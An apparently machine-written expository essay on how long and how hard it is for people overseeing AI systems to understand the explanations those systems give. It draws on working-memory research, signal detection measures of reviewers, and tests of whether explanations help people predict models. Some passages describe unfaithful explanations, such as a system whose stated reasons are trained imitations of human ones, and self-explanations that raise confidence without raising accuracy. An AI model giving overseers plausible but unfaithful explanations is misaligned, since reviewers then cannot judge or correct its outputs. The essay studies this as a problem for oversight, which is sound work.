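# Measuring the Human Comprehension Cost of Explanations Given to Overseers

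## What it costs to understand an explanation

People who oversee AI systems usually see some explanation along with the output. A credit model comes with a list of the factors behind each score, and a language model may show its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it wrote before its answer. An explanation is anything an overseer sees that accounts for an output, and an overseer is whoever must judge whether the output is acceptable. The comprehension cost of an explanation is the time and mental effort a person needs to understand it well enough to do a stated task with it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see when they should.

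A software engineer might have six hours in a day to review sixty code changes from an AI agent, each with a written explanation of what the agent did and why. That leaves six minutes per change. If the explanations are thorough and each takes nine minutes to read properly, the engineer can review forty changes and leave twenty, or get through all sixty by reading some explanations badly. Shorter explanations would fit into the six hours, but perhaps only by leaving out the line that would have revealed a bug.

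*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a queue like this. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set out to use AI to double the number of merged code changes per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved without comment. The rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, so those figures give no sign that the lighter review let more bugs through. But an approval without comment doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the change.

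### Size, load and performance

Someone who calls an explanation "complex" may be referring to its size, its cognitive load, or people's performance when they use it. Size is a property of the text or diagram, such as the number of words in a justification or rules in a list, and a computer can count it without a human reader. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on a person's working memory (the small store in which people hold and combine information while thinking). Performance is what the person gets right on the task.

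Performance scores alone don't show whether a task was easy or people worked hard at a difficult one. Educational psychologists Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994), in *Instructional Control of Cognitive Load in the Training of Complex Cognitive Tasks*, distinguish the load a task imposes from the effort a person puts in and the performance that results. In their example, maze A is more complex than maze B, so most people will do better on B. But some will put little effort into A and try very hard on B, while others will try so hard on A that they do as well on it as on B, or better.

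In a test with ten changes, our engineer might judge them equally well with long and short explanations by concentrating harder on the long ones. The engineer probably wouldn't keep up that extra concentration for all sixty.

More material doesn't always mean more cognitive load. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, argue that load depends on how many elements a person must process at the same time, which they call element interactivity. The periodic table has many symbols to learn, but a student can learn that Na is sodium without thinking about chlorine. Solving 3x = 9 involves far less material, but a beginner has to relate 15 symbols across the three lines of the solution, because no line makes sense without the others. By the same reasoning, a page of forty unrelated warnings could tax an overseer's working memory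 less than five rules that refer to one another, though the page would probably take longer to read.

Researchers seldom measure workload and performance together. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveys 97 papers that tested explanations on people. Its overview lists 25 papers that tested understanding with an objective task and five that measured workload, with only one paper on both lists.

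### Which reader, which task, which layout

A beginner has to handle the equation's 15 symbols as 15 separate elements, while someone who knows algebra retrieves the procedure from long-term memory and handles far fewer. Chen and colleagues treat this as a basic flaw in purely objective measures of complexity, because the same material can be hard for one person and trivial for another. For example, an experienced engineer reads "race condition" as one familiar idea, but a newcomer has to build it out of several unfamiliar ones. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller and more opaque one.

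The way an explanation is presented can add to the reader's mental load, beyond the difficulty of the content. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who learned to solve algebra equations by applying the same operation to both sides had more trouble than students who learned to move a term across and flip its sign. The problems were identical, but the first method makes students handle more elements. Writing down intermediate results reduces the load because the reader no longer has to hold them in mind.

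The effort needed to understand an explanation also depends on the task. Checking whether a loan refusal used a forbidden factor may take one glance at a list of weights. Predicting how the same model will treat the next applicant takes much more effort, even for the same reader with the same list. The time available also varies. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast decisions at a hospital bedside with scientific work, where the user may be willing to spend hours on an explanation. A measurement such as "this explanation takes four minutes" is therefore incomplete without the reader, the task and the format.

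### From "reasonable time" to three kinds of test

Lipton (2016) made an early attempt to define this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, where he criticized machine learning papers that called their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. One meaning he identified was simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can start with the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that produces the prediction in "reasonable" time.

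Lipton noticed that this could refer to two different amounts of work. A full decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions contains 2,047 nodes, but any one prediction passes through only ten questions, so auditing the whole tree is a far bigger job than checking a single decision. Lipton also conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but argued that the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range for a review team, since one order of magnitude separates a six-minute review from an hour-long one. The definition usefully implies that no type of model is inherently interpretable, since a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

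Lipton's definition describes a model, but later researchers mostly use simulatability to score how well a person can predict the model's output, given the input and any explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim included this prediction task in a wider proposal for testing explanations at three levels.

- **Application-grounded** tests put real users on the real task. Engineers review actual code changes, say, and researchers count the bugs they find with and without the explanation.
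- **Human-grounded** tests keep the people but simplify the task, often so that lay participants can do it. Predicting a model's output belongs here. So does a counterfactual task, in which a person sees an explanation, an input and the model's output, and works out what would have to change for the model to give a particular different output.
- **Functionally grounded** tests use no people. A program computes a stand-in for quality, such as the number of features a model uses.

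Each level of evaluation is cheaper than the one above it and further from what an employer wants to know. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the levels to inform one another, with computed stand-ins used mainly after human experiments had validated them. But Rong and colleagues report that only about a fifth of projects evaluating explainable AI involve human subjects, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes tests in real applications as rare in its field. Most evaluations therefore cannot have measured the time and effort a reader needs to understand an explanation.

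### Minutes, hits and false alarms

Three quantities describe what an explanation *e* does to a review, for a given overseer, task and layout:

- *c(e)* is the average number of minutes the overseer spends on an output that comes with *e*, including any checking that *e* prompts, up to the decision to accept or reject.
- *h(e)* is the probability that the overseer rejects or corrects the output when it is wrong, also known as the hit rate.
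- *f(e)* is the probability that the overseer rejects or changes the output when it is right, also known as the false-alarm rate.

Mental effort does not appear in *c(e)*, which counts only time, so it needs a measurement of its own.

The hit rate is useless without the false-alarm rate, since an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it, a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose handling the problem with signal detection theory, which separates two aspects of a person's judgement. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they report an error, given the evidence they perceive. The standard formula for sensitivity is

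$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as the overseers, illustrates its measures with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. An overseer with those rates and one with rates of 80% and 10% both have a *d'* of 2.12, so they are equally good at telling right from wrong, but the first is far quicker to reject. If six of the engineer's sixty changes contain a bug, the first overseer catches practically all six and sends back about 31 good changes, while the second catches about five and sends back about five good ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed bug does compared with a needless rejection, but an explanation that moved a reviewer from the second pattern to the first would not have improved their judgement. *Beyond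 Accuracy* also records whether the overseer named the actual fault, because a generally suspicious overseer will score some hits by accident.

Time and misses are linked in a model by Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*. They write the probability that an error survives *r* hours of review as

$$p(r) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)e^{-\kappa r}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability with no review, $p_\infty$ is the part that review cannot remove, and $\kappa$ is the reviewer's skill at checking. If a share *q* of outputs is wrong, *p* corresponds to *q*(1 − *h*). Suppose one output in five is wrong, review can never get that below one in twenty, and every three minutes of checking removes half of the remaining removable errors. The first three minutes reduce the probability from 20% to 12.5%, and the next three reduce it only to about 8.8%. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when the queue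 is long, a rational reviewer lets more drafts through unchecked and spends less time on the rest, because every minute on one draft keeps all the others waiting. Their equation for the human time a task consumes has no term for false alarms. They also assume the curve rather than measure it, including its implication that an extra minute of review always helps.

### What more detail might do

People disagree about whether that holds for minutes spent on a longer explanation. One view is that more detail gives the overseer more to check against. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the hope behind much of the field, which is that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can verify whether the reasoning is sound. A ten-step justification gives the overseer ten places where a mistake might show, which a bare verdict doesn't. On this view, more detail raises *h(e)* but also raises *c(e)*.

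The opposite expectation is that detail overloads people or falsely reassures them. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring down into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. Extra detail helps with the first but may well hurt the second, if the one important line sits among thirty unimportant ones and the reader has six minutes. Rong and colleagues found that explanations tend to improve people's sense of understanding but have mixed effects on tested understanding. An overseer who feels sure they have understood has little reason to keep looking. In that case, *c(e)* rises while *h(e)* stays the same or falls. Both expectations could be right for explanations of different lengths and for different readers, so experiments on error detection matter more here than the arguments.

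An explanation may also be false, even if it is easy to read. It is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. Lipton gives the example of a game-playing system in which one model plays and a second puts its strategy into words. The developers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its sentences can sound plausible without describing what the system did.

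Low comprehension cost alone is thus no sign of good oversight. Lipton also describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk, because such patients in the training data had received more aggressive treatment. If an explanation listed asthma among the factors lowering the risk, a doctor could read it in seconds and it would immediately look wrong. A smooth paragraph that mentioned only the patient's age and blood pressure would be just as quick to read, but would give the doctor no reason to object.

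## Limits of human working memory

The engineer with sixty code changes can deal with a long explanation by spending more time on it. Extra time helps less when an explanation requires the reader to keep too many things in mind at once. Psychologists have been trying to measure this limit since the 1950s, and their most famous estimate is seven.

### Seven items

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes two different limits, both near seven. One is a limit on how many values of a single quantity, such as the pitch of a tone, people can reliably tell apart. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made many mistakes with fourteen. However many tones they heard, they could reliably sort them into only about six classes.

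The limit that matters for explanations is on immediate memory, meaning how many items a person can repeat back after hearing them once. Miller first supposed that this memory holds a fixed amount of information, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. People can recall about seven decimal digits, or 23 bits. If 23 bits were the limit, they would recall 23 binary digits, at one bit each, but only two or three words drawn at random from a list of a thousand, at about 10 bits each. They actually recalled about nine binary digits and about five words. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly constant number of items, which he called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each contains.

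A chunk is a group of items that a person handles as one unit, and people can learn to make bigger ones. A beginner in Morse code first hears separate dots and dashes, then letters, and eventually whole words. Miller called this recoding. His colleague Sidney Smith drilled himself to hear binary digits in groups and rename each group, so that 101 became 5. Smith could remember 12 of the new digits, which gave him 36 binary digits when each new digit stood for three, and about 40 with larger groups.

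The amount of practice affected how much recoding helped. Volunteers who studied a recoding scheme for five or ten minutes improved less than Miller expected, apparently because they lost part of the next group of items while still translating the last one. Readers probably have the same problem when an explanation defines an abbreviation in its first line and relies on it in the third.

Miller suspected that the appearance of seven in both kinds of experiment was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", and he did not propose the number as a constant of the mind.

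### Cowan's four

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that seven items is too high an estimate of working memory capacity, because people in ordinary memory tests group the items and rehearse them silently. Experimenters can prevent this by showing a large array too briefly for anyone to form groups, or by having people keep repeating one word while the items appear. Adults then hold three to five chunks, about four on average. Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" make four chunks for someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS, and many more for someone who doesn't.

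Not everyone accepts the number. Cowan lists seven rival views, among them that short-term memories fade with time instead of competing for space, that different kinds of material have separate limits, and that every limit is specific to its task.

Even if the limit is four items, it doesn't transfer directly to an overseer reading a screen. Cowan leaves out experiments in which the display stays visible while people answer, because they can use the items they have in mind and then take in more from the display. An overseer can do the same, and so can get through far more than four items in total. Cowan also leaves out tasks in which people must store intermediate results, because those results take up some of the same space. An overseer who is halfway through working something out may therefore have room for fewer than four items from the explanation.

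### How many variables people can relate

Remembering a list is different from understanding how its parts affect one another. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tested this understanding in 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with the kind of data used. Each problem showed bar graphs of made-up results on an everyday topic, and participants completed a description by choosing the wording that matched the graphs. A simple problem might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Harder problems added variables that changed this pattern in turn, up to a total of five.

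In the main comparisons, the researchers kept the amount of material as constant as they could, so that any drop in performance would come from having to relate more variables. For example, they compared a pair of two-variable problems with a single three-variable problem that had the same number of bars.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four. With five variables, participants did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that four is about the limit. Confidence also fell as the problems got harder. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news release about the study, quotes participants saying "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track", even though they had the graphs in front of them.

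This small study used one unusual kind of puzzle, which the researchers chose because people can't easily break it into parts. Most explanations are easier to break up, but overseers might be slower than these participants to notice that they are overloaded. The University of Queensland (2005), announcing the results, quoted a warning, which the experiment didn't test, that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task, leave out some factors and make the wrong decision.

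### Twelve facts or four conditions

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) had already set out the theory behind the experiment in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*. Relational complexity is the number of variables a person must relate in a single mental step. Andrews, Halford and colleagues (2014), in *Planning Following Stroke*, illustrate it by counting slots to fill. "Fido is a dog" has one slot, "an elephant is larger than a mouse" has two, an addition such as 2 + 3 = 5 has three, and a proportion such as "2 is to 3 as 6 is to 9" has four. The measure describes peak load rather than total work, so a task with many steps is only as complex as its most complex step.

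Andrews and colleagues applied the measure to a puzzle in which people move coloured disks between poles. Of the 83 participants, 43 had had strokes. Relational complexity was a good indicator of which problems people found difficult, although it overlapped with simpler counts such as the number of moves.

Suppose a credit model's explanation lists twelve facts about an applicant, such as income, employer and number of credit cards, and the overseer has to check them against the file. The overseer compares one fact with the file, ticks it and forgets it. Each step relates at most two things, and no check depends on another. At ten seconds per fact, the job takes two minutes. A list of twenty-four facts would take four minutes, but no single check would be harder.

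A second explanation describes part of the model's scoring policy:

> High existing debt lowers an applicant's score by 40 points. Five years in the same job halves this penalty, but only for small loans if the applicant has no guarantor, and only for large loans if the applicant has one.

These three sentences are shorter than most lists of twelve facts. But an overseer who must decide whether the policy is reasonable has to relate debt, time in the job, loan size and guarantor, because each condition changes the effect of the others. Strangely, finding a guarantor raises the penalty from 20 points to 40 for an applicant with high debt and a long-held job who wants a small loan. The overseer has to find this by combining the sentences, because it appears in none of them.

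The same text is much easier to use for a narrower task. To work out the penalty for one applicant, the overseer can ask whether there is a guarantor, pick the matching sentence, check the loan size and then the job. Andrews and colleagues call this segmentation, which means breaking a task into simpler parts and doing them in succession. Segmentation can also help with the harder question. If the overseer considers only applicants with high debt and five years in the same job, four cases are left:

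| Points lost | No guarantor | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Small loan | 20 | 40 |
| Large loan | 40 | 20 |

The problem is now visible in the top row. The policy is the same as before, but the table combines some of the information for the reader.

The debt policy would also rank as harder than the twelve facts on element interactivity, the measure from the algebra example. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, an article on how to define the complexity of problem-solving tasks, describes element interactivity and relational complexity as closely related. Neither can be determined from the text alone. Andrews and colleagues say that estimating a task's relational complexity requires sound knowledge of how people do the task. For element interactivity, Chen and colleagues note that researchers can count the interacting elements in the material, but can only estimate what the reader already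 knows, through tests or a teacher's judgement.

### Intrinsic, extraneous and germane load

Element interactivity is a concept from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller and others developed in the 1980s to improve teaching. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas, 2019) presents the theory's central claim that working memory can process only a few elements of new information at a time, but that this limit effectively disappears for information a person has already organised in long-term memory.

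The theory divides load by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the content for a particular reader. In the debt policy, the four conditions create this load, and according to the theory, only a simpler policy or a more knowledgeable reader would reduce it. Extraneous load comes from the presentation. If the sentence about guarantors were in a footnote two pages later, the overseer would have to remember the rest of the policy while looking for it. A designer can remove that load without changing the policy.

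Germane load is the disputed kind. In 1998 the same three authors described it as a third contribution to the total load, from the work of learning itself. They assumed that when a better lesson reduced extraneous load, germane load replaced it. If so, a better lesson should leave the total unchanged, but numerous studies found that the total fell. In the 2019 version, germane load no longer adds to the total. The term now refers to the working memory that a learner devotes to intrinsic load instead of extraneous load, which leaves two basic kinds of load.

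Writing before that revision, De Jong (2009) accepts in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design* that working memory has limits but doubts that anyone can clearly separate the three loads. Material creates no load until someone thinks about it, so the "intrinsic" load of the material and the "germane" load of making sense of it may be much the same thing. The boundary with extraneous load is also unclear. In one experiment, researchers tried to vary intrinsic load by making a text's sentences more complex while keeping its content the same. De Jong points out that this seems to change extraneous load more than intrinsic load.

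De Jong's most damaging complaint is that researchers often work out the load after seeing the results. Many studies never measure load directly, and researchers infer that it was too high if students do badly on the final test. If students report a higher load but do well, researchers conclude that the extra load was germane. This lets the theory accommodate almost any result. De Jong also cites an experiment on finding faults in a distillery system, in which more varied practice improved performance on new problems without increasing reported load, so extra germane load doesn't explain the improvement.

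Sweller and colleagues agree that the usual measure, a single rating of mental effort, gives only an overall figure. Apart from redefining germane load, their reply rests mainly on a ten-item questionnaire by Leppink and colleagues, who reported that two studies supported separating intrinsic from extraneous load. Sweller and colleagues call the results promising but say more evidence is needed, with different questions and subjects. A company still couldn't use an overseer's ratings to say with confidence how much of the load came from the policy itself and how much from how the page presented it.

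For most purposes, a study of overseers doesn't need to classify the mental load an explanation imposes. It could give similar overseers the same policy in two layouts and compare their times and mistakes. Any reliable difference would come from the layout. This test would also avoid relying on results from classrooms, where the aim is lasting learning, whereas an overseer often needs only to reach the right decision.

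### From seven items to seven rules

Miller's figure of seven comes from people who heard unrelated items once, about one per second, and repeated them from memory. It would support limiting an explanation to seven rules or features, or nine at most, if each one were a single chunk and the reader had to hold all of them at once with no copy to look at, but overseers are rarely in that situation.

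How many chunks a rule contains depends on the reader, just as "race condition" is one idea to an experienced engineer and several to a newcomer. Brown, Mulder and Mulder (2024), in *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion*, survey research on how people understand software, including a study of debugging in which experts grouped code into chunks and moved steadily through a program. Novices were much worse at chunking and jumped around. (Researchers who study rule explanations also use "chunk" for a newly defined concept, which for the reader may be the opposite of a familiar unit.)

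A person's working memory capacity may change over time. Sweller and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who learned mathematics in one unbroken block had less working memory capacity afterwards than students who had gaps between sessions. If other studies confirm this, the engineer may have less capacity for the fiftieth code change than for the fifth.

A written explanation also reduces how much readers have to remember. Sweller and colleagues contrast speech, which disappears, with text, which readers can go back to. Skilled people take advantage of this, and Brown and colleagues report a finding that expert programmers use more external memory aids than novices do. Having information on a screen helps less with combining it, as the academics with the bar graphs found.

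A cap of seven is therefore too strict for some explanations and too lax for others. It would reject the list of twelve facts, which anyone can check one line at a time. It would accept the debt policy, which has only three sentences and four conditions, even though the policy's fault is hard to spot. The working memory limit applies to what the reader must combine at once. Length also matters, but mainly because longer explanations take more time to read.

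### Design advice that survives

Designers can still treat four as a warning. An overseer who has to relate four unfamiliar conditions in one step is likely to make mistakes, and with five may be guessing. Designers can reduce the number of conditions in that step by simplifying the policy or by laying out the cases as in the table above. Turning the debt policy into three bullet points would make it look simpler, but the overseer would still have to combine just as much.

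The advice to keep related things close together is also sound, because it doesn't depend on the exact capacity of working memory. Brown and colleagues describe a study of programmers that led to the same recommendation, to keep pieces of code that an engineer needs to relate near one another on the screen and to reduce the number of steps between finding a piece and using it. De Jong cautions that putting everything in one place can make a page unreadable.

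Familiar concepts also reduce load, but they make oversight somewhat harder. Andrews and colleagues give the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver can read it from a dial as a single number, but the dial doesn't show how speed would change if the distance or the time changed. An explanation of the pneumonia model could similarly combine asthma, age and blood pressure into one "frailty score". A doctor would have less to hold in mind, but wouldn't see that asthma was lowering the predicted risk. Overseers therefore need a way to inspect the parts of a grouped explanation.

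The right amount of help also changes with expertise. Sweller and colleagues describe an expertise reversal effect, in which teaching methods that help beginners become less useful as people learn more and can eventually hold them back. For instance, worked examples help novices, but more advanced students do better with problems to solve. If the same is true of overseers, an experienced loan officer will have to read past a definition sixty times a day because a new one needs it in every explanation.

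## Testing whether people can predict a model from its explanation

Designers can use working-memory limits to guess which explanations will be hard to follow. To measure how much a reader has learned from an explanation, researchers often test simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed a version of this test that measures how much better people predict the output with an explanation than without it.

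### The test step by step

One of the models in their study used facts such as age and education to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, each participant went through four phases:

1. Study 16 records with the true answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. Predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new records, without looking back at the first 16.
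3. Study the original 16 records again, this time with an explanation of each prediction.
4. Predict the model's output for the same new records as in phase 2, again with no explanations in view.

The score is the change in accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy after explanations} - \text{accuracy before explanations}.$$

Someone who gets 20 of 32 predictions right in phase 2 and 24 in phase 4 has gained 12.5 percentage points. Hase and Bansal attribute any such gain to the explanations. But no group repeated the phases without explanations, so some of the gain could come from seeing the same records again.

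In the counterfactual test, participants see a record, the true answer, the model's prediction and an edited version of the record, and they predict the model's output for the edited version. They do this once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original prediction. This tests whether they know what would change the model's output, whereas the forward test covers what the model does. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed that people work out the edit themselves, but Hase and Bansal supplied the edits because that made it easier to collect many answers.

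### How the answer can leak

Participants in the forward test never see an explanation of a record whose output they have to predict, because many explanations give the output away. LIME, one of the methods tested, approximates the model's behaviour around a single input with a simple weighted sum, and displays the weights along with the predicted output. If participants got 63% of predictions right without explanations and then copied the outputs LIME displays, their score would rise by 37 points even if they had learned nothing about the model. Written explanations can give the output away just as easily. For example, "the applicant's debts are too high" shows that the model refused the loan. According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies had used the same items for explanation and prediction.

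People can also score well by ignoring the model and answering the question themselves. The income model was right about 83% of the time, so a participant who was good at guessing incomes could predict most of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test items so that the model was wrong on half of them, and someone who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the prediction. Participants also had to answer every item, because an explanation that covered only a few cases could look good if people skipped the others.

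Hiding the explanations makes the forward test partly a test of memory. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned in the earlier phases.

### Small gains in prediction

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. These were LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction; a prototype method, which shows a similar known case; a decision-boundary method, which shows step-by-step edits that flip the prediction; and a composite of the other four. The models classified income records or movie reviews. Before seeing explanations, participants predicted about 71% of outputs correctly for income and 63% for reviews. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same 2,166 responses grouped first by type of data and then by type of test.

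| Explanation | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were significant at the 5% level. Among 20 comparisons, about one would reach that level by chance even if no explanation helped, so the evidence for either method is modest. The study was also too small to rule out useful effects. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on income records runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the composite's result on reviews is uncertain by 11 points in each direction. Participants read at their own pace, and the analysis doesn't compare the gains with the time they spent.

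One review in the counterfactual test shows how an accurate explanation can still fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review had "teary" in place of that word, and some other changes. The rule only covers reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help participants predict the model's rating of the edited one.

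Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers. The composite explanation was among the best rated for both kinds of data, but it didn't reliably improve participants' predictions for either.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, argued that prediction is too hard a test, because people may learn a few things about a model without knowing how those things combine. Their models distinguished fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, which people can do only about 60% of the time. Each of the 173 participants guessed the model's verdict on a review, then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the experience described. In training rounds, participants saw the confidence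 change as they typed, and most groups also saw highlights on the words that influenced the model's verdict. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, so participants didn't have to remember what they had learned for long.

None of the explanations reliably improved participants' guesses, which were right between 53% and 61% of the time in every group. The editing results varied much more. Participants without explanations flipped 12.4% of test verdicts by BERT, a neural language model, by editing. The figure was 31.6% for participants who had trained with highlights and a list of the 20 strongest words for each verdict, both taken from a simpler model that imitated BERT. These participants were no better at guessing verdicts than those without explanations.

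An overseer who knows that phrases like "my family" push a model towards "fake" can watch for such phrases, even if the overseer can't add up the effect of every word in a review. A study that measured only prediction would have found these word lists useless.

### Written explanations

A weight or a rule specifies which inputs it applies to, but the reader of a written justification has to work this out. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used such expectations in a counterfactual test of language models' explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They generated follow-up questions for each explanation and discarded those that the explanation gave no basis for answering. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the reader's expectation matches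 the model's answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so an explanation about all meat will usually be more general than one about pork.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's precision was 81% when it wrote its reasoning before the answer and 84% when it justified the answer afterwards. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, then said it was not hard to find pork belly there. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (a correlation of 0.01). A justification can therefore be coherent and factually correct but still mislead the reader about what the model will do next.

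A precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because Chen, Zhong and colleagues didn't test people without explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added that comparison, again with GPT-4, by then an old model. The accuracy of its 28 volunteers rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The sample is small, but it is bad for an overseer to become much more confident while hardly becoming more accurate.

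Hong and Roth also read participants' reasons for their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. They helped little when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, and a persuasive but irrelevant detail sometimes led participants to abandon a correct prediction.

### CoXAM, a model of the reader

Accuracy scores show whether people can use an explanation but not how they use it. To study this, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, built CoXAM, a computer model of the reader. They compared two explanations of small neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. The first was a list of weights. The reader multiplies each attribute by its weight, adds the results, and chooses an answer based on whether the total is positive or negative. The second was a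 decision tree. The reader compares one attribute at a time with a threshold and follows the matching branch until reaching an answer.

The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud while using both weights and rules. With weights, some students did rough arithmetic, while others remembered only which attributes pushed the answer which way. With rules, they followed the tree from the top. When they had to change an attribute to get a different output, they worked backwards from the weights or moved a value across a threshold in the tree, but some repeated a change they had made earlier. The researchers identified seven strategies and programmed CoXAM to imitate them.

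CoXAM's memory holds each weight, and each part of a rule, as a separate record. A record's activation is

$$A = \ln\Big(\sum_j t_j^{-0.5}\Big) - m + \varepsilon,$$

where $t_j$ is the time since the record's *j*-th use, *m* counts mismatches with what the person is trying to recall, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The person recalls the record only if *A* is above a threshold. Leaving out noise and mismatches, a weight last read 100 seconds ago has an activation of −2.3. If the person read it again 4 seconds ago, the activation is −0.5. With a threshold of −1, the person would remember it only in the second case.

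A tree may be hard to remember partly because each question in it needs separate memory records for the attribute, the threshold and the branch to follow, while each weight needs only one. Following a path through three questions takes about ten successful recalls, including the final answer. If each recall had an independent 95% chance of success, the person would complete the path about 60% of the time.

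The next part of CoXAM turns what the person has read or remembered into a decision. It treats thinking as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence until the person commits to an answer. For someone doing rough arithmetic with weights, the strength of the evidence is

$$e = \frac{\left|\sum_r w_r x_r\right|}{\sum_r \left|w_r x_r\right|},$$

where $x_r$ is the value of an attribute and $w_r$ its weight. Contributions of +6, −2 and +1 mostly agree and give *e* = 0.56, while +6, −5 and +1 nearly cancel out and give 0.17. The probability of choosing the answer that the evidence favours, and the expected time to decide, are

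$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ae/\nu^2}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{e}\tanh\!\left(\frac{ae}{\nu^2}\right),$$

where the *e* raised to a power is the usual mathematical constant, *a* is the effort the person puts in and $\nu$ is the noise in their thinking. With $\nu$ and *a* both equal to 1, the person chooses the favoured answer 75% of the time in the clear case and 58% in the close one. Doubling the effort in the close case raises that to 66%, but the decision takes nearly four times as long.

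Finally, CoXAM chooses a strategy by weighing the chance of being correct against the time needed. The value of a strategy is

$$V = U - \gamma T,$$

where *U* is the probability of matching the AI's answer, *T* now includes time for reading and arithmetic, and $\gamma$ is the price the person puts on a second. In simulated wine trials with the explanation in view, following the tree was correct 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds. Judging by the direction of the weights was correct 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds. A reader for whom a second is worth more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy would do better to use the tree. An overseer with a long queue may therefore be making a reasonable choice when settling for a less accurate way of reading.

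These times are rough because Bin Rawshan and colleagues assumed one second for each item read and two for each calculation, and did not try to match people's response times precisely. A manager could use CoXAM to judge which strategy is likely to be quicker, but not to decide how many minutes to allow for a review.

### Rules that people can read but not recall

The main study had 340 online participants and, by the researchers' count, over 27,600 trials. Each participant saw weights, rules or a hybrid that switched at random between the two from trial to trial. They first predicted the AI's output in 40 trials, then changed one attribute to try to get a different output in 40 more. Participants could see the explanation on some trials and had to rely on memory on others. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and did not take part, so the results come only from people who had shown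 they could follow the explanations.

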